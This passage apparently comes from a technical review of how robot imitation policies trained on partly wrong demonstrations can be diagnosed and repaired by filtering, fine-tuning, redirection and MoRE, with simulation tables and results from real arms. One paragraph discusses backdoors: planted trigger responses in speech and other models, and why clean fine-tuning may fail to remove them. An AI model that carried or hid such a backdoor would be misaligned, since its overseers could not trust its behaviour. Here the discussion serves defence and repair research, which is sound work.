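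The assumption that demonstrators share an intention suits these cases. Everyone in the air hockey study wanted to hit the puck, and a miss was usually close to a hit. The study's synthetic errors were also random and centred on the right action.

A coherent wrong mode breaks the assumption because some of the operators intend a different action. Suppose the right action is 0, the wrong one is *D*, and both occur in the same state:

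- If *D* is at most *r*, both actions lie within the radius of every recording. The loss then has no reason to prefer the right one.
- If *D* is between *r* and 2*r*, only actions between *D* − *r* and *r* are close enough to both groups. With *r* = 0.4 and *D* = 0.6, an ideal fit lands between 0.2 and 0.4, which neither group intended.
- If *D* is more than 2*r*, no action is close enough to both, and the policy has to abandon one of the groups.

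In the middle case, the size of the wrong group hardly matters. An ideal fit moves as far from the right action when 5% of the demonstrations are wrong as when 23% are, so Counter-BC could do worse than plain averaging. For widely separated groups, Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to collapse to a single mode. They say that when operators have different goals, someone must first divide the dataset by intention. This is the identification problem that Counter-BC was supposed to avoid.

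### Planted errors are easier to find

Li and colleagues compared planted and natural errors on robomimic's can task. In one dataset, 60 of 240 demonstrations carried a planted defect. In another, the demonstrations from the worse operators counted as bad. They scored every demonstration using the policy's loss and checked what fraction of the 60 most suspicious ones were bad. This fraction, the precision at 60, was 1.00 for the planted defect and 0.43 for the worse operators.

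A score of 0.43 means that about 26 of the 60 suspect demonstrations are bad. Picking at random would score 0.33 if the natural dataset kept robomimic's proportions, in which a third of the demonstrations come from worse operators. A perfect score on planted errors is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on natural data.

Part of the gap may come from the labels, which rate the operator rather than each demonstration. The scorer may have correctly passed some good demonstrations by "worse" operators and flagged poor ones by "okay" operators. Since the worse operators' data can also improve a policy, the scorer should be judged by how the policy performs after filtering rather than by agreement with the labels.

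Influence functions address that question. They estimate how a policy's performance would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training, without retraining the policy each time. The usual formula is

influence of demonstration *d* = −∇*J*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*d*),

where ∇*J* is the direction in which small changes to the policy's weights would most improve performance, ∇ℓ(*d*) is the gradient of the training loss on *d*, and *H* describes how the total training loss curves. A positive value means that giving *d* more weight should help. *CUPID* (2025) applies this approach to robot demonstrations. Li and colleagues group it with DataMIL, another method that selects demonstrations for their effect on performance.

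*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tests CUPID on the multi-operator data for three robomimic tasks. Methods that chose demonstrations people would call high quality did not always produce the best policies. The best results on these mixed datasets came from a version of CUPID that weights estimated influence and a separate quality measure equally. In other settings, the quality measure made the policy worse. Relying on it would be risky where a consistent error is possible, because a smooth, efficient delivery to the wrong place may look high quality.

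*Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that simple influence scores are noisy and tend to select many near-duplicates, which leaves parts of the task uncovered. Its method scores each observation-action pair by its highest influence on any validation example, instead of its average influence, so a pair that matters only at one difficult moment can still score well. But the validation examples have to be correct. If some of them show the cup released at the displaced point, the bad demonstrations will appear helpful because they help the policy predict those examples.

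## Experiments that edit a contaminated policy

Once the bad demonstrations are identified, the most reliable fix is to retrain from scratch without them, which takes about as much compute as the original training. An edit starts from the contaminated policy and updates its weights for a few hundred steps. Redirection has worked best in simulation so far, though it doesn't suit every dataset. Brief fine-tuning on clean demonstrations has been unreliable against a coherent wrong mode, and gradient ascent has usually damaged the policy.

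### How each edit changes the weights

All three edits use gradient steps, like ordinary training. They differ in which observations they use and in where they move the policy's action:

- Clean fine-tuning takes an observation from a good demonstration and moves the policy's action towards the one recorded there.
- Redirection takes an observation from a bad demonstration, near the branch point, and moves the policy's action towards the right one for that situation.
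- Gradient ascent takes an observation from a bad demonstration and moves the policy's action away from the one recorded there.

In the earlier example, the right release point is 0, the wrong one is 1, and an averaging policy with 23% bad demonstrations releases the cup at 0.23. Suppose each step changes the release point by a fifth of its distance from the action used in training. The first step of either fine-tuning or redirection moves it from 0.23 to 0.18, and ten steps bring it to 0.02.

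Gradient ascent moves the release point to 0.08 in the first step and past the right point, 0, to −0.11 in the second. The steps grow with the distance from 1, so the release point reaches −3.8 after ten steps. Nothing in the objective stops the policy at the right action. If the policy had started at 1.1, gradient ascent would have moved it further from 0 at every step.

Researchers therefore limit gradient ascent. Li and colleagues raise the loss on the bad demonstrations only up to a target level, which they recalculate every 50 steps from the policy's own losses. They also stop the edit if the loss on good demonstrations rises too far.

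Redirection needs a source for the right action, because the bad demonstration doesn't contain it. In the cup data, Li and colleagues took the 770 frames around the branch point, just under a second from each of the 30 bad demonstrations. For each frame, they retrieved an action taken in a similar state in a good demonstration and trained the policy towards it. They also penalised large changes to the policy, to protect the rest of what it had learned.

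### Why clean fine-tuning may leave a mode in place

Li and colleagues report in one sentence, without a table, that clean fine-tuning "wins outright" on zero-mean action noise, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The likely explanation for why noise and a wrong mode differ is an inference, because none of these studies compared the gradients in the two cases.

A policy trained on shaky recordings makes small, scattered errors at many points in the task. Good demonstrations show the right actions in the same states, so they correct those errors directly.

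When the bad demonstrations are consistently wrong, the policy may already fit the good ones at the branch point. A large network can tell recordings apart by small differences, such as the exact position of the cup, and learn to release at 0 in scenes from good demonstrations and at 1 in scenes from bad ones. Its error on the good demonstrations is then close to zero, so further training on them produces almost no gradient. The wrong action remains in any new scene that resembles a bad recording. Beyond the branch point, the good demonstrations include no examples from the wrong path, so fine-tuning on them gives no training signal there.

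How far this applies depends on the policy. If the network can't distinguish the scenes and releases at 0.23 in all of them, every good demonstration pulls it towards 0. Good demonstrations also correct a policy that draws the wrong mode 23% of the time. Under the log-probability loss, each one raises the log-odds of the right mode, with a gradient equal to the remaining probability of the wrong one. That gradient is 0.23 at first but only 0.05 once the wrong mode is down to 5%, so the last few failures take longest to remove. Noise can also persist, since a policy that memorised every recording separately would keep its shaky actions as well as its wrong mode.

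Research on backdoors offers a partial analogy. A backdoor is a planted wrong response that a model gives only when its input contains a certain trigger. In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech kept accuracy high but failed to remove the planted response. Fine-tuning should be more likely to correct a robot policy, because good and bad demonstrations share many states, whereas clean speech never contains the trigger.

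The fine-tuning settings also matter. *TARE* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to two sets of models with backdoors and found that the attack still worked 1.5% of the time on one set and 36.9% on the other. Another repair method, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher, at first removed the backdoor from none of 14 models because the teacher had been fine-tuned at a learning rate that left its own backdoor intact. With a teacher that had lost the backdoor, the method worked on 13. A failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning cannot work.

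### Corrections where the robot goes wrong

If the problem is that good demonstrations seldom cover the scenes where the policy errs, corrections collected in those scenes should help more. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated a robot that several users correct in turn while it works. The users were programs with fixed preferences that took over when the robot violated those preferences. After each session, the robot trained for 200 steps on a mix of new corrections, earlier corrections and its original demonstrations.

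One user, H, taught the robot to put the object down outside the goal. In a task with a three-jointed arm, the robot then succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% for a robot trained without H. When training continued without H, the bad placement faded quickly. The remaining users corrected it each time it happened, so the new data came from the situations where the robot was wrong.

A second habit lasted longer in the other task, where a robot carried an object through one of two gaps in a wall. H preferred one gap, and all the other users preferred the other. H's influence had raised the share of trips through H's gap by 66 percentage points. After eight more rounds without H, 10 points of that increase (15%) remained. Training kept reusing H's old corrections, which were still in the stored data. Deleting them and changing nothing else reduced the remaining effect to 1 point.

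A few bad demonstrations left in the fine-tuning data can thus preserve a wrong mode in the policy. This result comes from experiments with small networks and perfectly consistent users. When the remaining users disagreed about the gap, the wrong mode faded without any deletion.

The same experiments showed that a clean retrain of a robot that learns in sessions has to keep those sessions in order. Retraining on the remaining sessions in their original order produced the same policy as that of a robot that had never learned from the removed user, to within the random variation between training runs. Pooling the same data and training on it all at once did not, because the latest sessions no longer came last.

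### How MoRE redirects a policy

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Uncloning*, developed a form of redirection called MoRE, short for Mode Redirection. It needs examples that someone has labelled by mode, but not a matching right action for each wrong one. A classifier supplies the direction of the edit instead:

1. Train a small network to recognise the mode from the observation and the policy's own predicted action. For a diffusion policy, that prediction comes from adding noise to a recorded action chunk and letting the policy remove it.
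2. Freeze the classifier and choose which modes are acceptable.
3. Train the policy to reproduce the examples of acceptable modes, and to change its predictions on the other examples so that the classifier assigns them to an acceptable mode.
4. Discard the classifier and run the edited policy as before, at its original speed.

The third step minimises

retain loss + γ × redirect loss.

The retain loss is the ordinary imitation loss on acceptable examples, so using it alone is the same as clean fine-tuning. The redirect loss is −log *q*, averaged over the unwanted examples, where *q* is the total probability the classifier assigns to the acceptable modes. The weight γ was 0.002 or 0.005, and every edit took fewer than 500 steps.

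The classifier takes the policy's prediction as input, so the gradient of the redirect loss passes back through the classifier into the policy's weights. If only one mode is acceptable and *q* is 0.6, the loss pushes up the classifier's score for that mode with a gradient of magnitude 0.4. This gradient shrinks toward zero as *q* approaches 1, whereas gradient ascent has no such natural stopping point.

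MoRE also leaves out many of the unwanted examples. A mask keeps an example only if the classifier gives its original mode a probability below 0.5. Before the branch point, the modes look alike, so the classifier is unsure and a small change can still send the robot the other way. Later in the recording, the robot is already following one mode, and the classifier recognises it easily. Wang and colleagues expect edits there to have little effect on the choice of mode and to make the robot's actions worse.

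On a task of pushing an object past a wall, the edited policy succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts with the mask threshold at 0.5 and in 72.7% without a mask. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7 gave almost the same result as 0.5.

The mask could cause trouble where bad demonstrations are the local majority. In the corner of the table where 20 of 26 cup demonstrations are bad, a classifier that reflects the local share would give the wrong mode a probability of about 77% before the branch point. The mask would then exclude the examples that need redirecting. A slight majority is probably harmless. In the T-shaped block-pushing task, 56 of the 96 demonstrations used for editing went right, but the policy edited to go left succeeded every time. Wang and colleagues did not test a large majority.

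### What MoRE achieved in simulation

The experiments count a rollout as a success only if the robot completes the task in an acceptable mode. Three of the four simulated tasks have two modes, going left or going right, and the fourth, Push-Pillars, has four, one for each route. Wang and colleagues edited the policy separately towards each mode and averaged the results. They also trained policies from scratch on the demonstrations of one mode only, which corresponds to a clean retrain.

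| Task | Completed before editing, any mode | Success before editing | Success after MoRE | Success after retraining on one mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 100% | 50.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Push-Wall | 74.0% | 37.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Push-Pillars | 86.0% | 21.5% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| Quadruped (walking robot) | 100% | 50.0% | 84.3% | 100% |

The average gain was 44 percentage points. On Push-Wall and Push-Pillars, the edited policies did about as well as retrained ones. On the walking task, the edited policy did almost 16 points worse than the retrained one. It rarely took the wrong route, but it failed to finish in about 15% of rollouts, whereas the original policy always finished.

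Wang and colleagues count each completed rollout as a success for exactly one mode, so the starting success rate is half the completion rate when averaged over two modes and a quarter of it when averaged over four. MoRE therefore had much more room for improvement than an edit of a policy trained on data with a minority of bad demonstrations. In the simulated cube tasks described earlier, for example, the contaminated policies already succeeded in 68.2% of rollouts.

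The unwanted modes also differ from the cup's displaced release because they complete the task and aren't a small minority. In Push-Pillars, choosing one route means suppressing the other three. The results show that a short edit can change which of several working strategies a policy uses. The experiments don't test removing a minority mode that fails, though in principle this should be no harder, as long as the two kinds of demonstration share enough states before they separate.

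Wang and colleagues compared MoRE with two other methods that avoid retraining. Contrastive preference learning, which updates the weights from wanted and unwanted examples, reached 90.3% on Push-T but only 49.5% to 67.7% on the other tasks. DynaGuide, which steers the policy during each rollout without changing its weights, raised success to 70.0% on Push-Wall but had no effect on Push-T or the walking task. It also took more than eight times as long to produce an action.

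MoRE doesn't need the original demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues edited the Push-T policy using 100 labelled rollouts from the policy itself, its success rate was 88.0%. The method could therefore help a team that has a policy but no access to its training data, provided someone can tell the modes apart in the rollouts.

### Training on the wanted mode alone

Wang and colleagues also tested each part of the loss separately on the walking task. This gives the most direct evidence about clean fine-tuning.

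| Edit | Success | Completed in any mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 100% |
| Retain loss only | 49.0% | 100% |
| Redirect loss only | 27.0% | 53.0% |
| Both | 84.3% | 84.7% |

Training the contaminated policy further on the wanted mode alone left success essentially unchanged, at 49.0%. The robot still walked well but took the unwanted route about half the time. A policy trained from scratch on the wanted mode succeeded in every rollout, so the demonstrations were sufficient. The failure therefore came from starting with the contaminated weights, from the short training, or from both.

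This fits the inference above, since a policy that already reproduces the wanted route has little to learn from more examples of it. But the edit took fewer than 500 steps, and a longer one or a higher learning rate might have worked. In the cup trials on a real arm, a short period of fine-tuning on clean demonstrations fixed most of the failures in one type of policy but far fewer in another.

Using the redirect loss alone was worse than not editing the policy, because nothing protected the robot's ability to walk the route. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) reports a similar effect in vision-language-action models. Without the part of its loss that preserves wanted behaviour, task success fell from 78% to 64%.

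### Larger models and real robots

The vision-language-action model π0.5 was harder to edit. Here the classifier takes as input an internal state from just before the action expert instead of the predicted actions. On Push-Wall, editing raised success from 41.0% to 72.0%, compared with 82.0% after retraining on one mode. On Push-Pillars, the edited model completed the task in 87.0% of rollouts, but it used the chosen route in only 59.0% and still took an unwanted one in more than a quarter. When two of the four routes were acceptable, success reached 70.3%, close to the 72.3% from retraining.

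On a real arm, Wang and colleagues recorded 40 demonstrations of each mode and tested each edited policy 10 or 20 times.

| Real-robot task | Policy | Success after editing, by target mode |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a knife | Diffusion | 85%, 75% |
| Placing a bottle | Diffusion | 90%, 100%, 100% |
| Moving a block round an obstacle | Diffusion | 85%, 100% |
| Handing over a knife | π0.5 | handle first 60%, blade first 80% |

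In the bottle task, the researchers also allowed two of the three positions at once, which raised average success from 50% to 100%. In the knife handover, the robot still passed the knife blade first in 3 of 20 trials after the edit towards handle-first, and it failed to complete the handover in another 5. Wang and colleagues warn against treating MoRE as a certified safety measure.

*Foundation + Edited Checkpoints*, unsigned working notes on edits made with a script from the behavior-uncloning code, describes problems with some edits of π0.5 for a real knife task. With 100 steps, one edit moved the predicted actions in the correct direction by about 9% of the distance between the left and right modes. With 200 or 300 steps, it moved them in the wrong direction.

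Another kind of edit raised the classifier's average probability for the target mode to 0.998, but the predicted actions moved by at most 7% of that distance. The notes suggest that the internal state changed enough to change the classifier's output, while the action expert kept producing nearly the original actions. A high classifier score is therefore poor evidence of a successful edit, especially when the same classifier guided the edit. These checkpoints had not yet been run on the robot, so the notes can't show how often such problems cause failures.

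### Fourteen methods on one dataset

Li and colleagues compared redirection with 13 other methods on robomimic's can task, using the dataset in which 60 of 240 demonstrations carry a planted defect. They gave each method the same training budget and evaluated the policies over 500 rollouts. Contamination lowers a policy's success, and they measured recovery, the share of that loss an edit restores. A clean retrain scores 100%, an edit that changes nothing scores 0%, and a negative score means the edit made the policy worse.

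| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Redirection | 12% to 33% |
| Clean fine-tuning | −3.5% on average, from −36% to +49% |
| NPO | −68% |
| SimNPO | −85% |
| Task vector | −94% |
| Blindspot | −97% |
| SSD | −98% |
| EU-k, RMU, NegGrad+, Fisher | −101% each |
| Gradient ascent, SCRUB, relabelling | −46% to −130% |

Redirection was the only method that helped consistently, but it restored at most a third of the lost success. Its advantage over clean fine-tuning is also less certain than the averages suggest, because the best fine-tuning run recovered more than any redirection run. Fine-tuning could help or hurt depending on the random seed, so a team that tried it once could reach either conclusion.

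Most of the other methods come from research on making image classifiers or language models forget data. Several of them make the model fit the unwanted examples worse. NPO is a version of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the fit gets worse, while NegGrad+ combines ascent on bad data with ordinary training on good data. But a robot's bad demonstrations contain much correct movement. In the cup data, 47% of their frames come before the branch point. Making a policy fit whole bad demonstrations worse is therefore likely to make it worse at reaching for the cup and lifting it too. Pathak and Krishna saw a similar effect with their simulated arm, where gradient ascent on one user's corrections reduced task success from 76% to 54%, even though the method also trained on everyone else's corrections.

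Poor settings don't explain why the competing methods failed. Li and colleagues searched 32 configurations of these methods and added to each the penalty on large changes that redirection uses. A stronger penalty reduced the damage, but the best result, from NPO, was still −31%. The finalists they list don't include a tuned version of clean fine-tuning, the most important comparison after redirection.

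The success rates reported in the sweep imply that the contaminated policy succeeded in roughly 26% of rollouts, the clean retrain in roughly 56%, and the redirected policy in only 30% to 36%. If these estimates are right, the bad quarter of the demonstrations halved the policy's success rate, whereas failing in proportion to the bad demonstrations would have reduced it by only a quarter.

The paper's main text states that 13 of the 14 methods reduced success by 68% to 101%. The table contradicts this, since fine-tuning had an average effect close to zero and one method from the older batch reduced success by only 46%. The table does support the weaker claim that every method except redirection and fine-tuning made the policy clearly worse.

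### Mirrored Push-T

For a second test, Li and colleagues created a coherent wrong mode by reflection. They started with 206 good demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, then added copies of 80 of them with every position and action reflected from left to right. In these copies, which make up 28% of the 286 demonstrations, the robot pushes the block towards the mirror image of the goal.

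Diffusion policies trained only on the good demonstrations succeeded in an average of 72.6% of rollouts over five training runs. Policies trained with the reflected demonstrations included averaged 57.9% over three runs. The best contaminated run (63.2%) scored below the worst clean run (64.4%).

The researchers edited each of the three contaminated policies with clean fine-tuning and with two strengths of gradient ascent. They had fixed the weaker strength in advance. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, over 250 rollouts per policy.

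| Edit | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Rise in loss on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | +1.2 | −1.2 | −6.4 | −2.1 | 2% to 5% |
| Weaker gradient ascent | −0.4 | +3.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 | 6% to 19% |
| Stronger gradient ascent | +8.0 | +11.6 | +2.4 | +7.3 | 34% to 69% |

Neither clean fine-tuning nor weaker ascent had a reliable effect. Stronger ascent recovered about half of the lost success, but it damaged the policy's fit to the good demonstrations so much that the safety check stopped all three edits after 150 of the planned 200 steps. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wrong mode being damaged more than the right one, since the loss on the reflected demonstrations rose by 141% to 250%, much more than the loss on the good ones. They consider the resulting policies unfit for use and the result exploratory.

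The fine-tuning experiment shows that a short run at a low learning rate doesn't repair this policy, but it doesn't show whether other fine-tuning would. Li and colleagues intended fine-tuning as a control that would change nothing, and chose a low learning rate at which training was stable. At four times that rate, 200 steps of training on the good demonstrations raised the loss on them by 12%. Such a rise can be temporary when training restarts at a new rate, and a longer run might have reversed it and then weakened the wrong mode.

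### When redirection has nothing to edit

Li and colleagues had also planned to test redirection on mirrored Push-T, but first they checked whether the data suited it. To have a comparable good action to retrieve, redirection needs frames in which a bad demonstration shows the wrong action while the robot is still in a state that good demonstrations cover.

The check scored every frame of the reflected demonstrations by how far its action and its state each were from those in the good demonstrations. The action was clearly different in 15.7% of frames, but only 3.65% of all frames had both a clearly different action and a familiar enough state. This was below the 5% minimum the researchers had set beforehand, so they did not run the edit. They had based the minimum on the cup data, where the branch point takes up 8.6% of the frames in the bad demonstrations. With stricter definitions of a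 different action, the share fell to 0.85% and then to 0.19%.

This is because reflection changes the whole recording. Unlike a bad cup demonstration, a reflected demonstration differs from the good ones in both its states and its actions, so they have almost no stretch in common where the robot could be redirected.

MoRE's success on Push-T is consistent with this, because the left and right routes led to the same goal and the robot could still choose either one at the start. The two datasets came from the same benchmark, but their modes were related differently. Whether redirection is possible therefore depends on how the demonstrations overlap, which a team can check before editing anything.

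The 5% minimum comes from one dataset. MoRE worked almost equally well when its mask included only examples with a probability below 0.2 for the unwanted mode, so a brief branch point could be enough if the policy nearly always passes through it. Li and colleagues never ran the edit on the reflected data, so nobody knows whether 3.65% of the frames would have been too few.

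## Trials on real robot arms

On a physical arm, 30 bad demonstrations out of 130 made two very different policies fail most of the time. Li and colleagues trained ACT and π0.5 on the cup data, in which the bad demonstrations all show the displaced release. They compared each contaminated policy with one retrained on clean data and with versions edited by redirection, clean fine-tuning and gradient ascent. Redirection restored most of the lost success in both policies. Clean fine-tuning did so only in π0.5, and later results from largely the same team suggest that the length of the fine-tuning had a large effect.

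### How the trials worked

The team chose 20 starting positions for the cup and gave every version of each policy one attempt from each, 200 attempts in all. This way, no version could do well just by getting easier starts.

The researchers scored the attempts from video. They shuffled the 200 clips, removed anything that identified the policy, and didn't look up which policy each clip showed until they had finished scoring. Blind scoring helps prevent scorers from being lenient towards an edit they hope will work. It made little difference here, since the blind scores matched those noted during the trials in 199 of 200 cases. The exception was an attempt by ACT after gradient ascent, for which the researchers used the blind score.

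An equipment fault interrupted the trials of the contaminated ACT policy for 29 minutes. For that policy, the team used the four complete blocks of five attempts that followed the interruption, under a rule they had set before scoring.

### Success counts

The table gives every result. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which Gao and colleagues recommend for success rates near 0 or 100% because the usual approximation is unreliable there.

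| Policy | Version | Successes out of 20 | 95% interval | Positions where only the clean retrain succeeded | Positions where only this version succeeded | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Clean retrain | 20 | 84–100% | – | – | – |
| ACT | Redirection | 18 | 70–97% | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| ACT | Clean fine-tuning | 9 | 26–66% | 11 | 0 | <0.001 |
| ACT | Gradient ascent | 7 | 18–57% | 13 | 0 | <0.001 |
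| ACT | Contaminated | 5 | 11–47% | 15 | 0 | <0.001 |
| π0.5 | Clean retrain | 19 | 76–99% | – | – | – |
| π0.5 | Redirection | 17 | 64–95% | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| π0.5 | Clean fine-tuning | 18 | 70–97% | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| π0.5 | Gradient ascent | 8 | 22–61% | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| π0.5 | Contaminated | 2 | 3–30% | 17 | 0 | <0.001 |

The *p* values come from McNemar's test, which compares two versions position by position and ignores positions where both succeeded or both failed. If the two versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded at any remaining position. The *p* value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

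The contaminated policies and those edited by gradient ascent did clearly worse than the clean retrains. Redirection did not differ significantly from retraining in either policy, but the test could easily have missed a real difference. Even if redirected ACT had failed at five positions where the clean retrain succeeded, *p* would have been 0.06, so Li and colleagues don't claim that redirection and retraining are equivalent.

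Gradient ascent did less harm in these trials than in the robomimic comparison. With it, ACT's successes rose from 5 to 7 and π0.5's from 2 to 8, though gains of that size could be due to chance.

### A small, steady error in aim

The recorded joint positions show how the contaminated π0.5 policy failed. The arm turns on its base to carry the cup, so the base angle when the gripper opens measures aim. The table gives means and standard deviations.

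| Version of π0.5 | Successes | Base angle at release | Base angle at grasp | Mean carrying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean retrain | 19 | 15.1° ± 1.6° | −20.6° ± 0.8° | 2.95 s |
| Redirection | 17 | 14.3° ± 1.5° | −16.6° ± 5.8° | 2.43 s |
| Clean fine-tuning | 18 | 13.8° ± 2.3° | −15.0° ± 8.8° | 2.87 s |
| Gradient ascent | 8 | 13.3° ± 1.8° | −15.5° ± 7.0° | 2.33 s |
| Contaminated | 2 | 11.3° ± 1.5° | −17.2° ± 5.9° | 1.92 s |

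The contaminated policy let go 3.8° short of the clean retrain's average. At a reach of 30 cm, for example, that would move the release about 2 cm to the side. Its release angles were as tightly grouped as the clean retrain's, so the error was consistent. When one attempt by each policy was picked at random, the clean retrain's had the larger release angle 96% of the time. That figure was 78% after gradient ascent, 65% after fine-tuning and 63% after redirection, where 50% would mean no difference.

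In 17 of the 18 failures, the arm swung at the end of its movement and knocked the object over, which Li and colleagues call "sway and knock". The contaminated ACT policy failed this way in 14 of 15 cases. After redirection, neither policy made this error, which the bad demonstrations had taught. The few remaining failures were of other kinds, such as dropping the cup short of the target or running out of time. Fine-tuned ACT still made the error in 8 of its 11 failures.

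Success follows release angle, as Li and colleagues write, but only roughly. Fine-tuning and gradient ascent left π0.5 with average release angles half a degree apart, yet the policy succeeded 18 times after fine-tuning and 8 times after gradient ascent. Success may require errors no larger than about that angle, or the rest of the movement may matter too. After gradient ascent, the arm still swung at the end of 60% of attempts, compared with at most 5% after fine-tuning or redirection. Its final positions were also about three times as scattered, and a typical last video frame shows the cup standing beside the target. These results are consistent with gradient ascent pushing the policy away from the wrong action without supplying the right one.

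The clean retrain always gripped the cup at nearly the same base angle, while the contaminated policy's grasp angles varied widely. This variation is harder to explain, because the good and bad demonstrations should look alike until the branch point, which comes after the grasp. Perhaps the operator also picked up the cup differently in the 30 bad recordings, or perhaps this training run happened to learn a less consistent grasp. The variation cannot have caused most of the failures, since none of the edits corrected it and fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded 18 times with the most varied grasps of all.

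### Far more failures than the theory predicts

π0.5 failed in 90% of attempts and ACT in 75%. By the earlier reasoning, π0.5 should fail only about 23% of the time, because it roughly samples its actions. ACT roughly fits the median, so it should rarely fail if the bad demonstrations are spread evenly.

Chance cannot explain this, because a policy with a true failure rate of 23% would fail at least 15 times out of 20 only about once in a million sets of trials. The contamination share alone doesn't explain it either, because success in the simulated cube tasks fell only roughly in proportion to that share. The pattern in the cup task also appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 to fold a towel with a PiPER robot arm. The contaminated policy succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and the policy retrained on clean data succeeded in 16.

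A blend of the two release points would explain why the error is so steady, and the policy would then fail from almost every position if the target doesn't tolerate an error of that size. Such blending is plausible for π0.5 because the flow policies in *Much Ado About Noising* lacked distinct modes. But other flow and diffusion policies keep modes separate. In *MARS Policy*, a flow-matching policy finds several valid paths in a two-dimensional navigation task, and the random starting noise determines which one it takes. The diffusion policies of Wang and colleagues took each of two routes about half the time before any edit.

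The release angles in the bad demonstrations could show whether the policy averaged the correct and wrong releases or adopted the wrong one outright. A weighted average with 23% of the weight on the wrong release would give 11.3° only if the release angle in the bad demonstrations was about −1°. If that angle was near 11°, the policy adopted the wrong release.

In that second case, the time spent at each position could explain why the policy followed the minority of bad demonstrations. In a good demonstration, the base turns from about −20° to 15°, passing 11°. In a bad one, the arm would stop there and open the gripper. Training weights each frame equally, so 30 bad demonstrations outweigh 100 good ones near that point if each spends more than 3.3 times as long there. A policy that sees only the current images and joint positions can't easily tell whether the arm is moving or has stopped.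 The median action would then be wrong too, which would explain ACT's result. This explanation is a conjecture, and it requires the good and bad paths to be close in the other joints too.

Repeated draws could also push the failure rate above 23%. Suppose a policy draws the wrong mode 23% of the time, draws again with each chunk of actions, and cannot recover from a wrong draw. It would fail in 73% of attempts with five draws near the branch point, and in 91% with nine. In the cup data, however, the branch point lasts just under a second, about as long as the 25 actions ACT carried out before predicting again, so there is time for only one or two draws. Li and colleagues tested whether the timing of new predictions affects how often the wrong mode appears. In 10 trials, the difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from what they expected.

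The researchers think the cup's position matters because the contaminated π0.5 policy avoided the error at only two positions. The policy would show this pattern if it copied the nearest demonstration, or if most of the demonstrations near the other positions happened to be bad. But with only one attempt per position, a policy with a 90% chance of failure everywhere could produce the same result. Repeated attempts at each position would distinguish between these explanations, as would a map of the good and bad demonstrations around each position.

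For ACT, the style variable may also have contributed, because setting it to zero does not guarantee the correct release. Chance differences between training runs are another possible cause, since the trials used only one contaminated policy of each type. The trials did not test either possibility.

### Fine-tuning worked on π0.5 but not on ACT

In the August results, clean fine-tuning recovered 16 of the 17 successes that π0.5 had lost to contamination, but only 4 of the 15 that ACT had lost. ACT's rise from 5 successes to 9 could easily be due to chance. The difference between fine-tuned π0.5, with 18 successes, and fine-tuned ACT, with 9, is much less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006, treating the trials as independent).

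The two policies differ in design, starting weights and training, any of which might explain the gap. The evidence is strongest for the amount of fine-tuning. In October, Zhang and colleagues reported results for fine-tuning runs of different lengths.

| Task and policy | Contaminated | Clean fine-tuning | Redirection | Clean retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, ACT | 5 | 9 (200 updates) | 18 (200 updates) | 20 |
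| Cup, π0.5 | 2 | 2 (250 updates), 15 (1,000 updates) | 17 (250 updates) | 19 |
| Towel, π0.5 | 2 | 5 (250 updates) | 15 (250 updates) | 16 |

After 250 fine-tuning updates, π0.5 had not improved on the cup task, while ACT had gained four successes from 200. After 1,000 updates, π0.5 had recovered 13 of its 17 lost successes. The August split therefore can't be a fixed difference between the two types of policy.

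Neither 2 nor 15 matches the 18 successes reported in August, although the contaminated, redirected and clean counts on the cup task are identical in both papers. Chance could explain the difference between 15 and 18, but not the one between 2 and 18. The August policy therefore behaved like one fine-tuned for longer, though that doesn't establish how long it was fine-tuned.

Even 1,000 updates is not much training. The bad demonstrations average about 300 frames each. If the 100 good ones are about as long, they contain some 30,000 frames in total. ACT's fine-tuning used 3,200 training examples, roughly a tenth of the good data. The short run on π0.5 used 8,000, about a quarter, and the longer run used 32,000, or about one full pass. Neither paper reports a comparably long run for ACT. The trials show that a very brief run doesn't repair ACT, but a full pass over the good data might do much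 better.

The longer run took 55 minutes of computation, compared with 15 minutes for redirection and more than 15 hours for full training of π0.5. It succeeded 15 times and redirection succeeded 17 times, but with 20 trials this difference is too small to show which method is better.

Simulations by the same team help explain why fine-tuning needs more updates. On the three cube tasks, each edit used 1% of the computation of full training. Clean fine-tuning raised success from 68.2% to 73.7%, and redirection raised it to 90.3%. Fine-tuning on good examples selected to match the branch point reached 77.8%, while redirection reached 81.3% even when applied around randomly chosen moments of the bad demonstrations. Correct actions for scenes from the bad demonstrations thus raised success more than extra training on the relevant part of the good ones. This supports the idea that good demonstrations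 seldom cover the scenes where a contaminated policy goes wrong.

Pretraining may also matter, because ACT had nothing comparable to π0.5's. π0.5 might therefore have retained the right behaviour, which fine-tuning could then restore. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) offers indirect support. In its experiments, models learned simulated tasks one after another, with a little data from earlier tasks mixed into the later training. When 2% of the earlier tasks' data was reused this way, success on those tasks fell by about 10 to 20 percentage points in pretrained models and 40 to 50 in small models trained from scratch. A few steps of fine-tuning restored skills that the pretrained models seemed to have lost.

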